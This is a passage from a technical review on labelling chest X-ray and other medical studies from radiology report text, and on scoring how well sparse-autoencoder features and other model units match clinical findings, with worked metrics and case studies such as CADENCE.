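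| Sentence | Correct status of the effusion | NegEx | ConText | NegBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of consolidation, edema, mass, pneumothorax, rib fracture or pleural effusion. | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| No pneumothorax but a small effusion. | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| There is no pneumothorax and the effusion has increased. | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |
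| No change in the effusion. | Present | Absent | Present, if "no change" is a listed pseudo-trigger | Present |
| History of effusion. | Historical | Present | Historical | Present |

Reading "no change in the effusion" as ruling out an effusion is a particularly damaging error, because the patient still has one. Adding "no change" to the NegEx phrase list fixes the error. The first list did not include the phrase, but the list for the larger Pittsburgh study did. NegBio should not need it, since "no" depends grammatically on "change", not "effusion".

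Radiologists often write without verbs ("No definite pleural effusion seen, no typical findings of pulmonary edema"), and the parser that Peng, Wang and colleagues used for NegBio could not analyse such phrases accurately. NegBio also mishandled double negatives such as "cannot exclude". It still did better than NegEx overall, with an F1 for positive findings of 0.87 compared with 0.81 on OpenI, and 0.94 compared with 0.89 on the other hospital's reports. But NegBio also has rules that remove uncertain findings, and without those rules its F1 on OpenI fell by about 7%, roughly to the level of NegEx. Most of the gain on OpenI therefore seems to come from handling uncertainty. The researchers had also designed the rules using other OpenI reports.

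Running two programs on the same text is an easy way to find errors. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes labels from NegBio and from the CheXpert labeller, the rule-based program that produces the standard MIMIC-CXR labels, with a separate category for cases where the two disagree. Those cases are a good place to start reading by hand.

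### Language models and local wording

A rule-based program that works well at one hospital can fail at another. *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* (Su, Babore and Kahn, 2024) compared medspaCy, a rule-based toolkit, with CAN-BERT, a language model trained on clinical notes. Despite the title, CAN-BERT is a fairly small classifier, not a chatbot. The study used 984 consecutive reports from a US health system, covering X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and other examinations. Two medical students, guided by a radiologist, marked 2,800 randomly chosen terms as negated or not.

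| | medspaCy | CAN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Terms marked as negated | 884 | 405 |
| Of these, correct | 315 | 311 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The two found almost the same number of real denials, but medspaCy also wrongly marked 569 terms as absent, about a quarter of all the terms it should have kept. Some of these errors may come from the definition of negation, since the annotators counted "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated and many programs would treat it as a denial. Even so, medspaCy's precision of 36% is far below the 97% that the larger Pittsburgh study found for NegEx in 2001. That study used a looser standard, under which findings from the patient's past also counted as absent.

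It is unclear how much CAN-BERT's advantage would improve the effusion labels. If each program kept its own error rates on the 1,000 reports above, medspaCy would mislabel 82 denials as effusions and wrongly discard 14 of the 60 real effusions, and a perfect unit would score an F1 of 0.49 against the resulting labels. CAN-BERT would discard only two real effusions but mislabel 86 denials, for an F1 of 0.57. Denials outnumber affirmations by almost seven to one, so the share of denials that a program catches matters most, and the two programs caught nearly the same share.

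Adapting the rules to local reports can greatly improve accuracy. For *Identify diabetic retinopathy-related clinical concepts and their attributes* (2022), Yu, Yang and colleagues collected 536 reports on photographs of the back of the eye, from 155 patients in Florida. Unmodified NegEx had an accuracy of 0.62. After the researchers added negation words found in 391 of the reports, accuracy on the other 145 was 0.93.

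Only 149 of the 896 lesions in the test reports were negated, so a program that never marked a lesion as absent would have been right about 83% of the time. If the accuracy reported for unmodified NegEx covers all lesions, it may have been less accurate than no negation detection at all.

Rule-based methods can perform almost as well as newer ones when the rules are suitable. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* compares *ContextD*, a Dutch adaptation of ConText, with two neural networks on the same ten splits of the data. Su and colleagues report F1 scores on radiology reports of 0.93 for the rules and 0.96 for the best language model.

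The most recent comparison suggests that language models help mainly with less direct wording. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026), a program receives a report and an image classifier's scores for nine findings, and has to flag any disagreement between them. This requires correctly reading whether the radiologist affirmed each finding. The researchers combined two real reports with two sets of scores so that each report and each set of scores appeared in one matching pair and one conflicting pair. A program that ignored either input could therefore get only half the answers right.

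On 131 such groups of four pairs, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 1,816 examples, was correct on 98.5% of the pairs, and NegEx-style rules were correct on 80.5%. The two did about equally well when the classifier gave a high score to a finding that the radiologist had denied or not mentioned. The model did better on the other cases, where the wording was uncertain or the radiologist affirmed a finding that the classifier had scored low. On a second set that included reports with disputed labels, the model was correct on 93.4% of the pairs and the rules on 75.3%.

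These numbers probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The correct answers came from another rule-based program, not from clinicians, and Cheng and colleagues revised the training recipe after evaluating an earlier version on the test sets. Without the extra training, the same model scored close to 50%, which is chance. This result is a reason to be cautious about using small models without further training, but it is only weak evidence about much larger ones.

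*Beyond Negation Detection* (2025), from a company that sells clinical text software, describes a pipeline that combines rules with a large language model and smaller classifiers. If the labels will be compared with a model's internal units, a reasonable starting point is to produce them with a language model, run a locally adapted set of rules on the same reports, and check the disagreements by hand.

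### Uncertain findings

Radiologists often can't tell from one image whether a finding is present, so they write "possible small effusion" or "atelectasis versus consolidation". Chapman and colleagues' first version of NegEx had no category for uncertain findings. It treated "versus" as a sign that a finding was absent, which was wrong all 16 times the word came up in the test. The current *negex* software can also return "possible".

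Once a program has identified the uncertain mentions, someone still has to decide how to treat them. Jain and colleagues measured how much this decision can matter by comparing report labels with image labels twice, first resolving every uncertain label in favour of agreement and then in favour of disagreement. For atelectasis, kappa was 0.46 in the first case and −0.01, no better than chance, in the second. For an enlarged heart, kappa ranged only from 0.29 to 0.34, and for medical devices the decision made no difference.

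Rafferty and Rajan found no consensus on how to label uncertain findings. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that uses the labeller of the same name, keeps "uncertain" as its own category, while labels for another large collection are often limited to yes or no. Rafferty and Rajan favour keeping the category. Some evidence suggests that uncertain wording also carries information. In the data from Jain and colleagues, an uncertain mention of edema (fluid in the lung tissue) raised the odds of a visible lung opacity almost eightfold.

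The safest way to test a unit is probably to leave uncertain studies out of the main score, then recalculate it twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. If the match disappears in either version, the result depends partly on how uncertain studies are counted.

A label also has to combine all of a report's mentions of a finding. If the findings section describes a small effusion and the impression only rules out a large one, the study should count as positive. A sensible rule is that, when mentions concern the same side of the body, a current affirmation overrides an uncertain mention, and an uncertain mention overrides a denial.

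### Why a radiologist may not mention a finding

Most findings go unmentioned in most reports. For *Modelling Radiological Language with Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016), Cornegruta, Bakewell and colleagues collected 745,480 chest X-ray reports from two London hospitals. The reports averaged 25 words, which leaves little room for anything beyond the main result.

Radiologists often don't mention a finding because it is absent, but they also leave out things they can see and consider trivial. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* attributes most of the disagreement between reports and images to findings that would not change the patient's care, such as arthritis of the spine, calcifications in an elderly patient, or the wires and tubes of ongoing treatment.

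A radiologist who compares a scan with last week's may write only about what has changed, leaving out findings that are already known. *Neuradicon* (Watkins, Gray and colleagues, 2021), a system for reading brain scan reports, puts such comparisons in a separate category because the researchers could not tell from an incomplete report whether the scan was normal. The same caution applies to reports on repeated chest X-rays in intensive care.

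Finally, radiologists overlook things. A radiologist who reviewed some of the disagreements for Jain and colleagues found that one was an effusion missing from the original report. Some visible features also have no established meaning, so nobody would think to report them. This may be true of many of the CT features in *Glyph*.

### How often reports and images disagree

The data from Jain and colleagues can be used to estimate how much it matters, for each finding, when a report doesn't mention it. In the table, which covers all 500 studies, unmentioned findings are counted as absent and uncertain wording is given the benefit of the doubt.

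| Finding | Positive on the image | Of these, positive in the report | Positive only in the report | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 261 | 208 (80%) | 13 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 93 (89%) | 65 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 164 (62%) | 50 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 78 (51%) | 31 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Edema | 78 | 52 (67%) | 49 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
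| Enlarged heart | 151 | 50 (33%) | 15 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Report labels missed two thirds of the enlarged hearts, so a unit that detected enlarged hearts perfectly would look imprecise. The labels missed few effusions, but 65 of the 158 reports positive for effusion had no matching finding on the image, so a unit that detected effusions perfectly would appear to miss many cases.

The report reader's instructions for broad categories lowered the figure for lung opacity in particular. But *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* shows an even larger gap for some findings. In its 1,000 studies, radiologists saw 121 enlarged hearts on the images, while another group found only 37 in the reports. F1 was 0.17 for enlarged hearts and 0.45 for consolidation. When a report mentioned a device or other foreign object, the image showed one 98% of the time, but the reports mentioned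 only 43% of the objects seen on the images.

More recently, Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check a sample of the public automatic labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and also report substantial disagreement.

None of these figures measures only the effect of reports leaving findings unmentioned, because two radiologists who read the same image will also disagree on borderline cases, and some of the public labels are wrong because a program misread the text. But the figures do show that the problem varies too much in size between findings for one correction to fit them all.

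### Three policies for unmentioned findings

If radiologists mention only 60% of effusions, the 60 positive reports in the 1,000-report example imply that 100 patients have an effusion. If all the denials are correct, the other 40 are among the 540 patients whose reports don't mention one. A unit that detects effusions perfectly would be active for all 100 patients, including those 40.

The usual policy is to *count silence as absence*. This keeps every study, with 60 positives and 940 negatives. But the perfect unit now appears to raise 40 false alarms:

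$$\text{precision} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60$$

Its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.75. A worse unit could easily score higher. If radiologists mention every large effusion and no small ones, a unit that responds only to large effusions will have perfect precision and recall because it matches what radiologists write down, even though it misses 40 patients.

Another option is to exclude studies whose reports don't mention an effusion, and compare the 60 whose reports affirm one with the 400 whose reports deny one. The perfect unit's precision then returns to 1. This works well for findings that radiologists routinely rule out, such as a pneumothorax, but badly for nodules, where only 14% of mentions in the Pittsburgh reports were denials. It works even worse for findings that few radiologists would bother to rule out, such as a calcified aorta.

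Studies excluded because their reports don't mention the finding are not a random sample. A healthy patient's report may list almost nothing but absent findings, while a very sick patient's report may cover only the main problems. Excluding the studies that don't mention the finding could then turn the test into a comparison of sick and healthy people, and a unit that responds to any sign of severe illness would score well.

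The remaining policy is to *treat silence as unknown* and estimate how many cases it hides. Let $y = 1$ if the patient has the finding, $r = 1$ if the radiologist affirms it in the report and $u = 1$ if the unit is active. Let $c$ be the share of real cases that radiologists mention. If they never affirm a finding that is absent, and if they are equally likely to mention it whether or not the unit is active, then

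$$P(y=1 \mid u=1) = \frac{P(r=1 \mid u=1)}{c}$$

The left side is the unit's true precision and the numerator on the right is its precision against the reports. For the perfect unit, the equation gives the correct value, 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about mentioning. Radiologists are more likely to write about a large effusion than a trace of fluid, and many units will also respond more strongly to a large one. If a unit is active only for large effusions, and radiologists mention 90% of those, the formula gives 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, which is impossible. A less extreme violation would give a believable number that is still too high. With enough data, it is better to estimate $c$ separately for small and large effusions, or for first scans and follow-ups.

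Another approach is to train a model to predict, from the report's text, what radiologists would see on the image. Jain and colleagues' VisualCheXbert did this and raised the average F1 against image labels to 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the standard labeller. However, it learned from an image classifier's predictions, so using its labels to test another image model is partly circular, because both models might rely on the same misleading features. VisualCheXbert can also infer one finding from another. In the same data, the odds of a lung opacity on the image were more than four times as high when the report described an effusion, so a unit that responds only to effusions could appear to detect opacities.

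Researchers could count silence as absence for the main result, repeat the analysis without the silent studies whenever there are enough denials, and estimate $c$ for the findings that matter most. To estimate $c$, radiologists would need to read some of the images without seeing the reports. Suppose they read 200 of the 540 silent studies and find 15 effusions. That suggests about 40 unreported effusions among all 540, with a plausible range of 25 to 65, which puts $c$ between 0.48 and 0.71. Even this rough range helps show whether a unit with a precision of 0.60 is making mistakes or detecting effusions that the reports left out.

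## Measuring unit responses and scoring the match

Comparing the unit with the report-derived pneumothorax labels requires one number from the unit for each study, but most models produce many. An image model often divides a scan into a grid of small patches and computes the unit's activation for each one. ECG models do the same for short pieces of the recording, and models of text or hospital records do it for *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or coded events such as a blood test.

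### Turning many activations into one number

Researchers call this step *pooling*. If $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the unit's activations on the $T$ patches of a study, the usual choices are the maximum and the mean:

$$a_{\max} = \max(a_1, \dots, a_T), \qquad a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

Suppose a scan has 196 patches and a small pneumothorax covers four of them. The unit's activation is 6 on those four and 0 on the rest, so the maximum is 6 and the mean is 24/196, or about 0.12. On a second scan, from a patient without a pneumothorax, the activation is 0.2 on every patch, so the maximum and the mean are both 0.2. Ranking the scans by maximum activation correctly puts the one with the pneumothorax first, but ranking them by mean activation puts it second.

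The maximum therefore suits findings that take up a small part of the study, such as a nodule or a single abnormal heartbeat. It also helps when a unit responds to only part of a finding, because the gaps in its response lower the mean but usually don't change the maximum. Such partial responses seem to be common. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes SAE features whose activation maps have holes inside the object they should cover, because different features respond to neighbouring patches of the same object.

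*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) reports an extreme case from a protein model, in which one SAE feature responded to only two positions in a region hundreds of positions long. Its recall was 1.1% when counted by position but 100% when counted by region. Similarly, a pneumothorax unit that responds only to the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung would score just as poorly when counted by image patch, but could still be excellent when scored by study.

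With the maximum, one stray activation is enough to mark a study as positive. If a unit responds by mistake to one patch in a thousand, at random, at least one mistake will occur in 18% of scans with 196 patches and 70% of ECGs cut into 1,200 pieces. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of patches, so a study with a frontal and a side view is more likely to score highly than a bedside X-ray with only one view. Comparing only images of the same view avoids this problem.

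The mean works better than the maximum for findings that extend over most of the study, such as fluid throughout both lungs, or when weak responses add up to useful evidence. In *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search text, summing the activations worked slightly better than taking the maximum, probably because the maximum discards repeated weaker activations. A compromise is to average only the few highest activations.

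Some researchers avoid pooling the unit's activations. Many image models also compute one summary list of numbers for the whole image, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the SAE only that list in most of its experiments, so each feature has a single activation per image. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the language model's activations over a passage before passing them to the SAE. On a scan, averaging that early could obscure a small finding before the SAE can separate it from everything else.

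A single number also loses the timing, which matters for patients monitored for days. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an SAE for 48-hour intensive care records in which each feature has up to four learned time windows. This lets researchers distinguish low blood pressure on arrival from low blood pressure on the second day. A scan and its report describe one moment, so time windows are rarely necessary for them.

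### Choosing the layer, the threshold and the patients

The same finding may be easy to read from one layer of a model and hard to read from another. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a model of hospital records. At the input, 46% of SAE features responded to only one type of token. By layer 6, the average feature responded to about 30 types, usually from the same broad category, such as laboratory tests or medications. Early layers are therefore a poor place to look for a diagnosis that depends on several measurements.

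The last layer isn't always the best. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), a study of text, found that features from the middle layers often gave the most accurate classifiers. Researchers can try every layer, as long as they choose the best one using different patients from those used for the final score.

Some match scores use the raw activation, while others need a threshold to decide whether the unit is on or off. For an SAE feature, zero is often too low, though it is a natural choice because most features are exactly zero on most inputs. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations are all on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are on text about international conflict in general. Raising the threshold far enough above zero turns what would look like a vague feature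 about conflict into a fairly precise one about nuclear weapons.

A threshold that works at one hospital may also fail at another, where the machines and the typical activations differ. Holland and colleagues standardised every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated at the hospital where they first looked for features. A standardised activation of 2 therefore refers to the same response at every hospital. If a new hospital's scanner raises all the activations, the increase will show up as too many active studies.

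Some SAE features, called *dead* features, never respond to any input. They waste part of the dictionary, and their number rises quickly with dictionary size. In the ECG model that Duan and colleagues studied, 21% of features were dead in a dictionary of 8,192, 49% in one of 16,384 and 70% in one of 32,768. Training on about ten times as much data raised the share in the 8,192-feature dictionary from 21% to 33%. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Duan and colleagues used it, as did Yeo and colleagues.

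Dead units have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and an undefined correlation with any label, so it makes sense to remove them before scoring and report how many there were. Including or excluding them changes the reported percentages. Duan and colleagues found 459 features that aligned with a single diagnosis, which is 5.6% of the dictionary but 7.1% of the live features.

Finally, all studies of one patient have to be used either for choosing a unit or for scoring it, not both. Patients in intensive care may have an X-ray every day, and these X-rays look similar. If Monday's scan is used to select the unit and Tuesday's to test it, the test partly measures whether the unit responds to features specific to that patient. Duan and colleagues divided their ECGs by patient, and so did Yeo and colleagues, who used 64% of the data for training, 16% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

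### Scoring one unit against one concept

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 studies, none of which were used to choose the unit or its threshold, the reports affirm a pneumothorax in 100. The unit is active in 120 studies, including 80 of those 100.

| | Report affirms pneumothorax | Report does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

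The counts are 80 true positives ($TP$), 40 false positives ($FP$), 20 false negatives ($FN$) and 860 true negatives ($TN$). "True" here means only that the unit agrees with the report.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{80}{120} = 0.67 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{160}{220} = 0.73$$

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{68{,}000}{97{,}488} = 0.70$$

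$$\text{AUROC (on/off)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right) = \frac{0.80 + 0.956}{2} = 0.88$$

Precision is high when nearly all the studies that activate the unit have the finding, so a unit that is active only for the five most obvious cases can have perfect precision. Recall is high when the unit is active for nearly all the studies with the finding, so a unit that is always active has perfect recall. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

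F1 doesn't use the 860 studies in which the unit was inactive and the report did not affirm a pneumothorax. It also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If researchers asked how well an inactive unit predicts a report without a pneumothorax, F1 would be 0.97 on the same table. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells and stays at 0.70 either way. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains that MCC is Pearson's correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship.

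The AUROC here treats the unit as either active or inactive. When comparing a positive study with a negative one, the pair counts as half if the unit is active on both studies or on neither. Researchers usually compute AUROC from the activations themselves, which requires no threshold and can give a higher or lower value. For instance, if the unit's activations are weaker on the 40 false positives than on the 80 true positives, the AUROC computed this way will tend to be higher than 0.88.

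Plain accuracy would be 94%, but a unit that never activates would get 90%. None of these numbers explains the 40 false positives, which could be unreported pneumothoraces or chest drains in patients with no air left around the lung.

### What happens when the finding is rare

Suppose the unit keeps its recall of 0.80 and its false alarm rate of 4.4%, and only the share of patients with a pneumothorax changes.

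| Share of studies with the finding | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | AUROC (on/off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

At 1%, there are 8 correct activations and 44 false ones, but the AUROC is unchanged. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists. An approved program for finding blood clots in the lungs detects 94% of them and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alarms are false and its F1 is 0.53. Radiologists who saw only the 94% and 95% figures would expect much better performance.

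AUROC is useful for comparing a unit across hospitals because it doesn't depend on the proportion of patients who are sick. Precision, F1 and MCC do depend on that proportion, and they describe what a person would find on opening the studies in which the unit is active. An F1 measured on a balanced test set, with 500 positive and 500 negative studies, therefore doesn't apply to a normal archive.

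Match scores can also fail to distinguish the right concept from one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this. In one test, they took the concept that fits a unit best and removed half of its positive labels at random, as if the concept were too narrow. In the other, they added positive labels at random until there were twice as many, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five did so reliably: F1, Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of studies in both groups divided by the number in either, which is 80/140 = 0.57 for the pneumothorax unit.

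AUROC failed, mainly on rare concepts. The ideal unit in the earlier example responded to all 50 pneumothorax cases. When only the 18 apical cases counted as positive, its AUROC was still 0.98, but its F1 would be 0.53.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect neuron-concept pairs, using neurons whose correct concept they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson's correlation reached 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81 and AUROC about 0.76. They suspect that scores based on the full activations did better than F1 because no single threshold suits every neuron. *MedSAE* (2025) uses Pearson's correlation to match the features of a medical image model to chest X-ray findings.

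AUPRC is the most disputed of the five. It is the average precision across levels of recall as the threshold is lowered. Klontzas and colleagues call it far more informative than AUROC for rare findings. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer it, and show that it can favour improvements in groups of patients where the finding is more common. For example, a unit that works well in intensive care and badly in the outpatient clinic could score higher than one that works fairly well in both. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* recommends looking at both AUROC and AUPRC when there is no natural threshold, which seems reasonable. If researchers also publish the four counts at one threshold, readers can calculate whichever other score they prefer.

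### CADENCE: matching ECG features to diagnoses

CADENCE, which Duan and colleagues published in July 2026, is probably the most complete example of such a comparison in medicine. They studied CSFM, a model that learned by filling in hidden parts of heart recordings from about 1.7 million people. The six-layer version they used reads a ten-second ECG from 12 leads, which record the heart from different angles. It cuts each lead's recording into 100 pieces of a tenth of a second, for a total of 1,200 pieces per ECG, each with 768 activations per layer.

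The researchers left the model unchanged and trained an SAE with 8,192 features on about nine million of these pieces, from 150,000 ECGs. They chose this dictionary size partly because it gave the most features that aligned with a single diagnosis. They then took each feature's maximum over each ECG, since an abnormal beat or a pacemaker spike lasts only a moment. They used these maximums to compute each feature's AUROC for 16 diagnoses on about 15,000 ECGs from other patients. They did the same kind of search over the model's 768 raw dimensions. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a classifier that could use all the SAE features at once.

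| Diagnosis | Best SAE feature | Best raw dimension | All SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heartbeat (sinus bradycardia) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Old or new infarct, lower wall | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
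| Low voltage | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The advantage of SAE features was largest for diagnoses such as right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. The features matched low voltage and a thickened left ventricle poorly, perhaps because cardiologists recognise both largely from the height of the waves, which the researchers had changed by rescaling every lead to the same spread. The classifier still reached 0.87 or more on both diagnoses, so the information was present but not captured by any single feature.

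The 0.10 gap between features and raw dimensions is from the last layer, where the features did best. The raw dimensions did best in layer 4, averaging 0.80, so comparing each at its best layer gives a gap of 0.08. In layer 1, the raw dimensions scored slightly higher than the features, at 0.74 against 0.73.

Duan and colleagues chose the best feature for each diagnosis on the full test set and then scored it on the same ECGs. They call these results "held-out", which is true only in the sense that none of the patients had contributed to training the SAE. Reusing the ECGs makes the scores somewhat too high, especially for the larger pool of SAE features, although with 15,000 ECGs the error is probably well below 0.10. They resampled patients for the confidence intervals only after choosing the features, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in that choice. Simon and Zou avoided the problem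 by picking the best feature for each concept on one set of proteins and reporting its F1 on another.

They also counted a feature as a match if it was reliably *less* active when the diagnosis was present. This is a sensible way to measure information, but a feature for normal rhythm could then be misleadingly named the best "atrial fibrillation" feature.

The bigger limitation is that the labels come from software rather than physicians. The ECGs are from the public collection MIMIC-IV-ECG. Software in the ECG system measures the waves and prints statements such as "frequent premature ventricular contractions", and Duan and colleagues made the labels by searching this text for keywords. An AUROC of 0.88 therefore shows that a feature agrees with the software, whose habitual mistakes count as correct answers. A keyword search may also treat "possible inferior infarct" as an infarct.

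For that reason, the results on PTB-XL matter more. PTB-XL is a separate collection of 21,799 ECGs from another country, with diagnoses by cardiologists. Without retraining anything, the researchers looked for the best single feature for each of five broad groups of diagnoses. These features had an average AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.720 for the best raw dimensions. The gap is about the same as before, which is good evidence that the advantage of SAE features does not depend on the software's labels. The lower scores are hard to interpret because a broad group such as "conduction disturbance" is a harder target for one feature than left bundle branch block.

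The PTB-XL result is weaker evidence about particular features. Duan and colleagues seem to have searched the dictionary again on the new data, so the best feature for a diagnosis in PTB-XL may not be the one they matched in MIMIC. A stricter test would fix the features and thresholds in advance and score only those features.

They also tested the effect of switching features off. For each of four targets, they trained a linear predictor on the model's last layer and found the SAE feature that contributed most to its output. On 80 clearly positive ECGs, they reduced this feature to zero in steps, converted the result back into the model's activations and recorded the new prediction. For left bundle branch block, the log-odds fell by 0.62, which would lower a predicted probability of 90% to about 83%. They fell by 0.40 for a wide QRS complex (a slow main heartbeat wave), 0.36 for age and 0.27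 for death within a year. Switching off a random feature of similar strength, or one for atrial fibrillation, had no effect.

The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have had the same effect. But a fall was to be expected, because the researchers had selected each feature for its contribution to that predictor. They had also added the predictor themselves, so the experiment shows that a diagnosis read from the last layer depends on the feature, but not that CSFM itself uses it.

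### When units and concepts don't pair off

Duan and colleagues looked for the best feature for each diagnosis separately, so the same feature could be the best match for several diagnoses. Whether this is acceptable depends on the research question. Suppose two units have these F1 scores.

| | Pneumothorax | Atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Unit B | 0.68 | 0.30 |

Choosing the best unit for each concept gives unit A both times, which suggests that the model represents both findings well. *One-to-one matching* allows each unit at most one concept and each concept at most one unit, and selects the pairing with the highest total score. Here, that pairing matches atelectasis with unit A and pneumothorax with unit B, for a total of 1.38, compared with 1.03 for the alternative. Atelectasis isn't unit A's best match, which makes the unit awkward to name, but the result no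 longer credits one unit with both findings.

One-to-one matching assumes that each concept has a single unit, and SAEs often break this assumption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In *feature splitting*, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *absorption*, a general feature stops responding to some of its own special cases because a more specific feature already covers them. For example, a pneumothorax feature might not activate for any apical pneumothorax. Both happen because SAEs are trained to keep few features active, which penalizes activating a general and a specific feature for the same patch more than activating just one.

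Splitting a concept across several units can severely lower match scores. If the 100 studies with a pneumothorax were divided equally among four units, each active for 25 of them and for nothing else, every unit would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. A researcher who looked at units one at a time would conclude that the model barely represents pneumothorax. Counting a study as positive when any of the four units is active would give an F1 of 1.

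*Many-to-many matching* allows for this by letting a concept match several units and a unit match several concepts. Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features in one layer of their protein model that matched at least one of 143 known concepts, or about 18 features per concept. Some features that matched the same concept differed in how specific they were to it. Of three that matched the same type of barrel-shaped protein, one was specific to that type and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two also responded to other barrels and scored 0.79 and 0.61.

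Combining units makes a good score easier to reach, so a combination needs testing on new patients even more than a single unit does. A combination is also harder for a doctor to check than a single unit. For example, the CADENCE classifier that had an average AUROC of 0.95 used all 8,192 features.

One response is to measure how widely a concept is spread. The usual tool is an *effective number*, which counts units in proportion to how much they contribute. If $p_j$ is unit $j$'s share of the total activation on studies with the concept, a common formula is

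$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Four units with a 25% share each give an effective number of $1/(4 \times 0.0625) = 4$. If one unit has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective number is $1/0.52 = 1.9$, so the concept depends on roughly two units although four are active. Another common formula, based on entropy, gives 2.6 for the same shares, so effective numbers are comparable only when they are calculated with the same formula.

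*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* (2026) introduces a Concept Fragmentation Score, the effective number of sparse features that represent each clinical concept. It also proposes a training method, HARP, to lower this score. While the dictionary learns to reconstruct the model's activations, HARP pulls the features that are active for an image towards the UMLS concepts in that study's report. It places the concepts in a curved space, which fits a hierarchy of general to specific terms more naturally than flat space does.

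On MIMIC-CXR studies held back from training, HARP reduced the fragmentation score to 22.3, from 76.9 with another method that uses the medical vocabulary but aligns each feature separately in ordinary space. Reconstruction was no worse. This comparison doesn't measure how much HARP would improve on a plain SAE. Aligning separate features in the curved space made fragmentation worse, which suggests that using the whole study's report matters at least as much as the geometry. HARP also reduced fragmentation on three other chest X-ray collections without retraining. Classifiers built on its features improved on two of them and performed about the same on the third.

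An effective number of 22 is still far from one unit per finding. A low number also does not by itself show a good match, because a dictionary with a single feature that is active for every patient would score 1 for every concept. The score therefore needs a measure of accuracy, such as F1, alongside it.

Because HARP was trained on reports, a later match between its features and radiologists' wording is less surprising. Testing on new patients doesn't remove this problem, because the same radiologists wrote those patients' reports. The three collections from other hospitals are a better test, but most of the labels in one of them, CheXpert, also come from report text.

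## How much agreement to expect by chance

A search through thousands of units will find some that match a concept by chance. Suppose none of a model's units is related to pneumothorax. Their AUROCs still won't be exactly 0.5, because in any limited set of patients, some units will activate slightly more for the patients who have the condition. A researcher who reports only the best unit is reporting the largest of these chance differences.

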